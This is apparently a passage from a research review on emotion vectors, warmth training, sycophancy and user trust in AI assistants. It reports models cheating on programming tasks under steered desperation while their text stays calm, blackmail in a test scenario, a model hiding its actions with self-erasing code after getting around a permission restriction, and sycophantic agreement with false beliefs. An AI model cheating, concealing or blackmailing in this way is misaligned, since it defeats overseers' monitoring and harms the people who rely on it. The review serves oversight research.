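When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the "calm" pattern in the programming tasks, the model cheated more, and its text included outbursts in capital letters and open speculation about whether it was supposed to cheat. Increasing the "desperate" pattern raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning read as methodical.

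This result is the closest to concealment of all the results on emotion vectors. The internal cause affected the outcome, but a person looking for signs of emotion in the transcript would have missed it. A firm that judged its assistant's sales pitches by their tone could miss such a cause too.

The researchers artificially added desperation to a model that nobody had trained to hide it, though, so the experiment didn't test a restriction. It showed that checking tone alone can't rule out concealment, but not that removing emotional language causes it. Anyone who inspected the code could still see the cheating, which is a reason to audit results as well as tone.

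### Do the results hold in other models?

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an independent reproduction on Llama 3.1, points out that Anthropic published no code and studied a single closed model. Other researchers have since found similar structure in models anyone can download. In Claude, the main dimension along which the emotion vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant emotions are. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

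One of the two models represented pleasantness strongly in its early layers and weakly in its late ones, while the other began to represent it only partway through. A developer therefore can't assume that a steering method for one model will work at the same depth in another. The match with emotional intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories, so part of what a vector captures comes from the text used to find it.

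The effect on behaviour has been harder to reproduce. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "calm" | 82% |

The nine-point spread that *Gemotions* cites is weak evidence that the vectors cause behaviour. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the difference between the highest and lowest rates is roughly zero to 18 points. Chance alone would put both agitated conditions above the baseline and the calm one below it about one time in twelve. The 86% baseline left little room for desperation to raise the rate, but it doesn't explain why calm lowered it by only four points. The steering may have been too weak for this model, or the model's blackmail may have other causes.

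### Emotions or situations?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether emotion drives even the Claude results. Stories about desperate people are also about people with few options left, so a vector built from them could represent that situation rather than the emotion. A model has learned to associate the situation with both the word "desperate" and extreme measures. Adding the vector would change behaviour under either explanation, so steering alone can't show which is right.

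Peiris cites Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. While that model attempted an impossible proof, its "desperate" vector rose with each failure and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds it odd that the model would be satisfied with a wrong answer and thinks the vectors were tracking whether it had found a way to finish. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so an emotional explanation fits this episode about as well.

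Comparing different kinds of misconduct gives a better argument for a single mechanism that responds to situations. In the same safety report, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, whereas desperation accompanied cheating. "Perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as the negative emotions. A single mechanism would explain these results more simply than a separate emotional explanation for each case, though simpler explanations aren't always right.

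Peiris proposes taking emotion readings from episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, for instance by using code that erased itself after getting around a restriction on permissions. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features without starting from a list of emotions. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but the safety report gives no emotion readings for the same episodes. If these readings were flat, a monitor that tracked only desperation would miss deliberate concealment.

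One result hints that emotion vectors cover only part of what matters. In the safety report, a feature for unsafe and risky code has a similarity of about 0.13 to the nearest emotion vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Removing a component with that similarity would shorten the feature by less than 1%, so a developer could remove the nearest emotion and leave the feature almost unchanged.

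Goldenberg and Gross object to the term "functional emotions". In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for a while, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. They think the vectors are learned representations of emotional concepts. For preventing harm, the steering results matter more than the label, because a concept that makes a model more likely to blackmail someone is worth controlling whatever it is called.

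Another of their points matters more in practice. Brain studies find that the same human emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. If a model's representations vary similarly, an average over 1,200 stories captures only what the stories have in common. Subtracting that average could leave in place the representation of fear that is active when a customer asks about her savings.

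### Training a model not to show emotion

The shallowest restriction is to train the model to write without emotion. The training signal depends only on the text, so a model can score perfectly by losing the internal pattern or by keeping it and choosing different words. (Training for warmth or coldness can also affect accuracy, which is a separate question.)

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such training may leave the representations in place and teach the model to mask them, a learned form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. They didn't test this hypothesis. The calm-looking cheating makes masking plausible, because it shows that a model's wording doesn't always reflect the pattern inside it. But it provides no evidence that practice in hiding emotion makes a model deceptive about other things.

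Some of their other findings suggest that masking isn't inevitable. The emotion vectors come from pretraining, but Anthropic's later training changed how strongly they activate. It increased activation of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased activation of intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Training can therefore affect the patterns themselves, although this training wasn't meant to suppress emotional expression, and training that is may work differently.

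Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one to stay neutral when a task goes wrong and the other, for the same number of steps, to follow an unrelated style rule, such as using short sentences. They would then give both copies the impossible programming tasks. If the neutral copy cheats less and its "desperate" readings fall, the training has probably affected the cause of the cheating. If only the outbursts disappear, it has taught the model to conceal. The results would support the stronger warning only if the neutral copy also lied more about matters unrelated to emotion, such as whether its code had passed a test.

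The researchers would have to derive new emotion vectors from each copy, because training might slightly change the direction of the pattern for desperation. The old vector would then give a low reading even if the pattern was as strong as before. The researchers could test whether the mechanism remained by adding the new vector and checking whether cheating still rose.

Sofroniew and colleagues would rather have models express such states openly, so that overseers can notice them. In a customer-facing assistant, this conflicts with removing emotional appeals, because language that alerts an engineer may also move a customer. The firm can avoid some of this conflict by leaving the model's written reasoning unfiltered for its engineers and removing emotional language only from the reply the customer sees. As long as the firm never trains the model on the filter's results, the filter can't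 reward the model for masking them.

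## Effects on accuracy, instruction-following and predictability

Making an assistant less warm, or worse at reading people, may also change how often it answers correctly. The best-known evidence comes from researchers who instead trained models to be warmer. Their results show that adding warmth can reduce accuracy, but removing warmth from an ordinary model won't necessarily produce a corresponding gain.

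### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they collected human ratings and measured how much more likely each reply was to follow words like "My friend said" than words like "The stranger said".

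The original and warm models answered 500 questions from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), along with 125 prompts about conspiracy theories. The researchers repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship to the model or what was at stake. They also added a false belief, both alone and alongside such a sentence. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything lately and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

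| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no reliable difference to the gap. In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, and in a press release Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, so neither figure describes the typical case. The average increase is still large for models that started with error rates between 4% and 35%. Errors rose by about 60% relative to their starting level, averaged over the four tasks.

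The warm models did about as well as the originals in arithmetic and refused harmful requests about as often. Only Llama-8B scored lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A developer who ran these standard tests would therefore have found few problems. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

### What the cold comparison shows

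Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates as much as warmth training did. They trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their originals, while Llama-70B improved somewhat. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested.

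The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included only the first two models. Adding GPT-4o broadened the comparison but made it less well controlled, because the cold version was unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate than the warm one. The lower rate may have done less damage regardless of style.

For a firm considering a restriction, comparing the cold models with the originals matters more than comparing them with the warm ones. Relative to the originals, training models to be cold mostly avoided a loss, and it brought a gain in one of the three. Even that gain may not come from the missing warmth, because the cold replies were also more concise and direct.

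The comparison also doesn't show how much harm the warm style did. The change in each model's errors combines the effect of training on these conversations at all with the effect of the warm or cold style. If the warm style adds 7 points of error and nothing else has an effect, the warm models' errors rise by 7 points and the cold models' errors don't change. The results are the same if the training adds 7 points, the warm style adds none and the cold style removes 7. To separate these cases, researchers need a model trained on the same conversations with the original replies.

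Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added this control. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. A third learned from "adaptive" rewrites, whose tone depended on the subject. Averaging their published scores over the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used:

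| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Adaptive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

The warm models lost about as much accuracy as in the Oxford experiment, but so did the models trained on unaltered replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss came from the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions, not from warmth.

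That conclusion goes further than their evidence. Their training did more damage to the models' abilities. The unaltered conversations alone lowered Llama's arithmetic score by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 27, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost almost nothing in arithmetic. The value of *t* was therefore probably smaller in the Oxford experiment, which also included much larger models. The effect of warmth also varied between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower after training on warm rewrites than on unaltered replies, while DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

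Shi and colleagues' prompting results also suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy without fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as they instructed it to be progressively warmer. A general instruction to be warm also cut its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instruction raised Llama-8B's arithmetic score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped it reason, but halved its medical reasoning score. Warmth seems to harm some models on some tasks, and neither team has shown how much of the original 7.4 points is due to warmth. The obvious next step is to compare unaltered, warm and cold versions of the same large models.

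The finding about false beliefs is harder to dismiss. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could not show much further decline, because the untrained models already resisted the user's view in only 4% to 6% of cases. Shi and colleagues also didn't test whether warm models trained on the casual conversations gave in more often when a sad user stated something false.

### Making an ordinary model less agreeable

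Ordinary models are sycophantic, and a restriction could in principle reduce this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant without special instructions agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, and an "objective" persona did so less often. Most of the questions were matters of opinion, so agreement wasn't necessarily an error.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that agreeable personas made open-weight models more sycophantic, some much more than others. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), steering Gemma 2 27B towards the role of a sceptic reduced its sycophancy rate by 9.6 points. Steering it towards agreeable roles raised the rate by at most 1.8 points, less than random changes of similar size did on average.

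In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of a restriction on current models. They had a language model play users who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, for example by insisting that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. A second model judged whether the assistant gave in without good reason and, in separate scenarios, whether the assistant ignored, misrepresented or overrode what the user had shared about their feelings and choices.

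The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that put accuracy first in a neutral tone. They also tested four of the eight models with a balanced prompt, which kept the rules about evidence and pressure but asked for proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two models.

| Model and kind of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
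| Gemini 3.8 Flash, feelings or choices mishandled | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, feelings or choices mishandled | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy-first prompt cut sycophancy in all eight models, but most of the improvement didn't require a colder tone. The balanced prompt achieved about 70% of the reduction in Gemini (39.5 of 57 points) and 79% in Astra. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt by hand against the same scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

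A firm could therefore let its assistant stay friendly but tell it to hold its position unless the customer offers a new fact. If the woman with the savings insisted that her fund would go to zero, the assistant could acknowledge that losing her job was frightening and still explain why the fund's fall didn't support her prediction.

### Following an instruction means working out what it is for

Restricting social modelling could also make an AI worse at following instructions, because people rarely say everything they mean. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this with an agent that helps a simulated person reach a gem behind locked doors. In one scenario, the person asks, "Can you go get the red key?", but there are two red keys, one within easy reach and one locked behind a blue door.

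Taken literally, the request is a question about what the agent can do, and even read as an order, it could refer to either key. But the person is already walking towards a blue key, which suggests that they will open the blue door themselves and need the accessible red key for the next one. An agent that didn't infer this plan might choose the locked key and delay them both. Human participants playing the agent inferred the plan only 56% of the time in this scenario, their worst result.

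Across 20 scenarios, some with clear instructions and some without, 52 people identified the intention 80% of the time. Each model did the task with a general prompt and with a prompt containing seven worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50% to 85%, DeepSeek-R1's from 60% to 80% and Gemma-3-27B's from 5% to 30%. Only GPT-4o's improvement, a gain of seven scenarios, was statistically reliable. The longer prompt also included extra rules about the task, so better social reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

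In a larger test, *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents vague versions of 500 real software faults and let them question a simulated user. Some agents worked with a second agent that inferred what the user wanted and kept notes on the user's preferences. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding the second agent raised the share of faults fixed from 51.9% to 63.4%. When the agents could also draw on earlier sessions with the same user, the share rose from 18.1% to 59.7%, although the paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%.

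Access to past conversations alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet search the raw records, its success rate fell from 18.7% to 14.4%. But the second agent added computation as well as user modelling, and it let the coding agent concentrate on the code. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers fully or partly accepted 86% of the second agent's 174 suggestions. The trial had no control group, so it can't show that they finished more work.

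User modelling also led to more cases in which the simulated user approved of failed work. With Claude Sonnet 4, the simulated user was highly satisfied despite an unsolved fault in 21.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% without the second agent. Zhou and colleagues read 44 such cases and found that users gave high scores for careful investigation and clear communication, with no sign that the agent had misled them. Still, training on those satisfaction scores would reward some failures.

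Saad et al. and Zhou et al. both added support for social reasoning rather than removing it from a model that already had it, so their results only suggest how much a restriction would reduce performance. The researchers who damaged theory-of-mind weights and units, as described earlier, measured performance on stories and language tests, not on tasks like those Saad and Zhou used. The reduction is likely to depend on how much an instruction leaves unsaid. "Put my money somewhere safe" requires much more inference about the speaker than "Sell 20 shares of this fund at noon."

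Models also have to interpret a restriction written as an instruction. In one prompt, Shi and colleagues asked models to reserve warmth for emotional content and not to add it unnecessarily. The models applied this too strictly and withheld warmth even in mental-health conversations, where the researchers wanted it. A model that understands less about why its developer restricted it may misapply the restriction more often.

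### The same question in a different mood

Shi and colleagues built EmoFact, a set of 1,664 questions and tasks from ten existing tests, to test whether emotional wording changes a model's answers. They made 13,312 versions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each one, and gave them to Llama-8B, a DeepSeek model and fine-tuned copies of both.

The remarks improved honesty under pressure in all six models, by 5 to 24 points, but reduced accuracy in medical reasoning in five of them. The ordinary Llama model's accuracy fell most, from 43% to 29%. That model sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by pointing the user to crisis services without answering the question. Happy remarks reduced accuracy least, but they produced the lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe replies in every model.

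The effect also depended on where the emotional remark appeared. In the Llama model trained to vary its tone, honesty rose by 36.8 points when the remark came after the question and by 12.0 points when it came before. A developer who tested only one order would have a poor idea of the model's behaviour with the other. Shi and colleagues compared these versions with bare questions, so some of the changes may come from adding any extra sentence. Testing an unemotional remark of the same length would show how much.

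Average scores can also make a model look steadier than it is. Suppose an emotional remark turns 10 of 100 correct answers into errors and corrects 10 other errors. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but 20 users get a different answer because of how they phrased the question. A better measure of predictability is the share of answers that change when the remark is added, compared with the share that change when the model answers the same question twice.

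It isn't clear that a colder style would solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the gap between the warm and original models widened by 4.5 points when users were sad, which suggests that *adding* warmth makes a model less consistent. In EmoFact, however, fine-tuning on examples resembling the test tasks reduced Llama's drop in medical reasoning from 14 points to 4, whether the researchers used a uniformly warm tone or varied it by subject. For that task, relevant training seems to have helped more than removing warmth would have.

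### Whether people can foresee the errors

A system can also be predictable in that its users know when to expect mistakes. Human-like cues, such as a friendly tone or a first-person voice, might help users anticipate mistakes if they expect a sympathetic chatbot to soften bad news, as a friend might. But the cues might mislead users if they assume that a chatbot that talks like a knowledgeable person also makes the mistakes a person would. Someone who can explain a drug interaction clearly can usually multiply two numbers, but a chatbot that can do the first may fail at the second.

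The errors described above would be hard to foresee. Checking a warm model's arithmetic would not have warned a user that it was worse on medical questions. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophancy failures in their conversations came after the assistant's first reply, so a user who tested it with only one question would have missed nearly all of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Pulipaka and colleagues all scored models' answers. None asked people to predict those answers, so their experiments can't show whether human-like cues make prediction easier. A direct test would give two groups of people the same factual answers from the same model, written in a human-like style for one group and a plain style for the other. After some practice, both groups would estimate how likely the model was to get each new question right.

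The researchers could score each estimate by its squared distance from the outcome. Someone who gave an answer an 80% chance of being correct would lose 0.04 points if it was correct and 0.64 if it was wrong. If the group that saw the plain style lost fewer points on average, removing the cues would have made the system's errors easier to predict.

### When the system should notice distress

A system that can't recognise distress can't adapt to it. An assistant that recognised the fear in the woman's message could use shorter explanations, offer her a human adviser or ask whether the transfer could wait until morning.

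Pulipaka and colleagues provide the closest evidence of the downside. Under the accuracy-first prompt, all eight models mishandled users' feelings or choices more often, significantly so in five. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed this increase. Of these failures, 51% were severe. A failure could count as severe if the reply might have been written without the user present, or if the assistant repeated its mistake after the user restated a concern.

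However, that prompt restricted what the models said and may have left their recognition of distress intact. None of these experiments disabled recognition and then tested replies to distressed users. Disabling it could also make models less honest. In EmoFact, desperate remarks improved honesty the most in all three Llama models. If those improvements depend on recognising desperation, a model that couldn't recognise it would lose them.

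Recognition alone isn't enough. The Llama model, for example, sent people to crisis services instead of giving them a medical answer. Some protections, such as a one-day delay on every large transfer, don't require recognition. But such rules protect people only in situations the developer anticipated, so the more a firm restricts affective modelling, the more situations it has to anticipate.

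## User trust and reliance in controlled experiments

The experiments on accuracy scored what models wrote, but a restriction may also change how people respond. They might trust a plainer assistant less and check its advice more carefully, or they might take its plainness as a sign of honesty and follow its advice more readily. Four randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 compared versions of a chatbot that differed in tone or in how much information they had about the user. Most added warmth or personal information to a plain assistant, so reading the comparison in reverse gives the effect of a restriction. This works for people using a chatbot for the first time, but people who lose features they are attached to may react differently.

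### A plain assistant that persuaded most

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for Harborview, a fictional city that floods often and is considering barriers that adjust themselves using sensors. In the scenario, experts had listed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

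The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using arguments the researchers had written in advance. The researchers also told it not to recommend a decision or disagree with the experts openly. They tested four versions that differed only in presentation: one warm, one tailored to the participant, one both and one neither. The warm versions opened by praising the question ("Great question") and added emojis. The tailored versions said they would explain things in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and drew analogies from them.

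| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget | Rated honesty and lack of bias (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% | 5.09 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% | 4.80 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% | 4.87 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% | 4.79 |

After adjustment for personality and experience with AI, adding warmth to the plain assistant reduced its effect on confidence by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), and adding tailoring instead reduced it by 7.6 points (1.0 to 14.2). Each reduction is about a third of a standard deviation. The assistant with both features differed from the plain one by 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

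The effect of removing warmth depends on whether the assistant also tailors its responses. Removing warmth made the assistant more persuasive when it did not tailor its responses and about 4 points less persuasive when it did, though the latter difference was not statistically reliable. On average, neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference to persuasiveness.

The 7-point effects warrant caution. The sample was large enough to reliably detect standardised effects of 0.20, but the observed effects were about 0.15, and effects that barely reach significance in a study of this size tend to be overestimates. The tailored answers were also 21 words longer than the others, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, but their interaction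 was significant.

"Warmth" here meant greetings, praise and emojis. The assistant didn't sympathise with anyone, and participants rated even the neutral versions above the midpoint for warmth. The trial fairly tests whether a firm should add features such as emojis to its assistant's replies, but it doesn't test well whether the assistant should sympathise with a frightened customer, for example by saying that losing a job is hard.

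Changes in confidence didn't carry over into decisions. Of the participants who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. Switching rates didn't differ detectably between the four assistants, but with only about 70 initial approvers per assistant, the comparison is imprecise. The rates for the neutral and warm untailored assistants were 2.8 percentage points apart, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The trial also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, and every reply ended by encouraging people to re-evaluate it, so some participants might have switched regardless of the arguments.

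### Personal details that bear on the choice

Tailoring had the opposite effect in a trial closer to the case of the woman with the savings. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 American investors rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers used real company data but hid the names, and they chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. The assistant argued for one of the six possible orders and presented it as its own judgement.

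Rahman and colleagues varied style and context separately. With style personalisation, the assistant matched its reply length, punctuation and hedging to the participant's personality, and without it, the assistant wrote flat, plain statements. With context personalisation, it tied every reply to the participant's values and to a fact about their life, such as their job, age, income or household. Every version used the same evidence about the companies and the same sequence of arguments.

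With the personal facts, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them, and the odds of a larger move towards the assistant's ranking doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the participant's style had a smaller effect (53% compared with 41%), which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed participants' ratings of the assistant's trustworthiness, intelligence or correctness, but people who received the personal arguments reported being more influenced.

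The two trials probably disagree because they used personal information differently. An analogy with gardening adds nothing to the case for or against a flood budget, whereas a person's age and income are sensible things to consider when choosing investments. Even so, the stocks recommended by the assistant with personal facts were no better suited to the people it knew about, because the researchers assigned its ranking by rotation, without regard to who the participant was. The assistant used people's jobs and incomes to make whichever ranking it had been given look like a good fit. This comes close to manipulation even if every fact in the argument was true, and a firm could do the same to promote a favourite fund.

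However, the personal facts changed the order of people's preferences without making them detectably stronger. When participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, the gap between the assistant's first and last choices moved about 27 points in the assistant's favour, with or without the personal facts. The facts may mainly have led people to switch between two stocks they already liked about equally. The version without them could still use participants' initial rankings and reasons.

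### What five days of use changed

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user profile matters more as a person gets used to a chatbot. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions; for another, it received summaries of earlier conversations; and for the third, it received a description of the participant drawn from a long survey about their life, habits and personality.

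Most of the changes during the week occurred in all three groups. The table separates this daily trend from the effects of personalisation. The figures are in points on each measure's own scale, except for disclosures, which the researchers counted in the chat logs.

| Measure | Average change per session | Difference made by memory | Difference made by a survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None detected | None detected |
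| Perceived competence | +0.14 | None detected | None detected |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | +0.11 | None detected | None detected |
| Personal disclosures counted | +0.16 | Rose faster, by a further 0.10 per session | No detectable difference on average |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | 0.34 lower at the first session | 0.39 lower at the first session, then narrowed by 0.05 per session |

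Repeated use seems to matter more than personalisation, but the trial provides weaker evidence about repeated use because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot but all had five sessions. Closeness might have grown because of the conversations, because the topic changed every day, or because people became used to the questionnaire. About a tenth of participants also dropped out, possibly those who liked the chatbot least. A group that answered the questions every day without talking to a chatbot would help to separate these explanations.

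Memory can't have caused the first-day drop in willingness to take advice in the memory group, because that group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to the guidance on tailoring replies, which was the same for both personalised chatbots.

At the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in both the no-memory and memory groups, but not in the survey group, whose chatbot was given facts from a questionnaire. The survey group was 0.30 points more comfortable asking an expert than the no-memory group was. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from questionnaire facts feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this. If the result holds up, deleting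 the questionnaire profile would make people slightly less comfortable asking others for advice, which few would expect.

### How strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B, at five strengths, to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. When seeking a relationship, the model joked, simulated emotion, claimed life experiences and confided in the user. It was friendliest at +1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. In a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

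Participants became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions (above 0) than to the relationship-avoiding ones (below 0). On scales from 0 to 100, they reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and felt 10.3 points better understood. They also reported relying on the chatbot 2.7 points more, but this measure combined wanting to discuss problems with it and saying they had used its advice, so it isn't evidence about actual decisions. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

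Attachment peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, where many people seem to have found the chatbot too friendly. A restriction that tones down an extremely effusive companion could therefore make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 existing models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of 0.28. That is below the peak, so making such a model less sociable should lower attachment.

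Friendliness did not measurably change average wellbeing after four weeks. The difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a friendlier version, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month.

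Friendlier versions of the chatbot were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the colder ones. Sadness at parting increased over the same period, especially in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. An estimated one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The evidence for this estimate is modest, because the test looked for an effect in only one direction (p = 0.025).

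To study repeated exposure, Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation. A month later, the friendliness of that conversation had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship. In the other trial, the friendlier versions had raised this desire by 5.8 points after four weeks of daily use. Both trials randomly assigned people to a version, so this contrast is better evidence for an effect of repeated exposure than a simple trend over time. However, people were not randomly assigned to a trial, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the contrast.

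At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards with the coldest version, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% with the others. The topic of conversation affected self-reported reliance more than the chatbot's friendliness did. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss politics, a difference that would remain if a company changed only the chatbot's tone.

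Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on its appeal or on participants' wellbeing, although participants clearly noticed the memory. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people rated the friendlier versions 13 points more personalised. If a company deletes stored memories but keeps the friendly manner, users may therefore keep much of the feeling that the chatbot knows them.

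### The four trials compared

The table treats each comparison as a restriction and gives its effect on users. The persuasion column covers changes in attitudes or ratings.

| Trial | What the restriction removes | Persuasion | Trust | Reliance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Greetings, praise and emojis, from an untailored assistant | Rises by 7.7 points | No detectable change | No detectable change | One conversation |
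| Yazan and colleagues | Explanations based on work or hobbies, from a neutral assistant | Rises by 7.6 points | No detectable change | No detectable change | One conversation |
| Rahman and colleagues | A style matched to the user's personality | No detectable change | No detectable change | No reliable change | One conversation of up to ten minutes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments tied to the user's life and values | No detectable change | No detectable change | Share who change their ranking falls from 59% to 35% | One conversation of up to ten minutes |
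| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues | Memory or a survey profile | Stated willingness to take advice is higher at first | No detectable change in perceived competence | No detectable change in bad suggestions accepted | Five days |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking behaviour | Not measured | Not measured, but users feel 10.3 points less understood | Self-reported reliance falls by 2.7 points | Four weeks |

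None of the restrictions in these trials detectably changed trust where researchers measured it. This includes the investment trial, where decisions changed the most.

### Why trust and reliance part

Whether people follow an adviser depends on the options, what they already know and whom else they could ask, as well as on how much they trust the adviser. Suppose a customer thinks her own choice of fund has a 50% chance of being right, and she follows the assistant whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. If her estimate of the assistant's chance falls from 80% to 60%, a questionnaire will record much less trust, but she will still follow its advice. A fall from 52% to 48% would reverse her decision, even though the questionnaire may not detect the change.

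An argument can also change a person's decision without changing their opinion of the adviser. When the assistant in the investment trial connected a stock to a participant's income, it gave them a reason to prefer the stock. They could accept that reason without thinking any better of the assistant.

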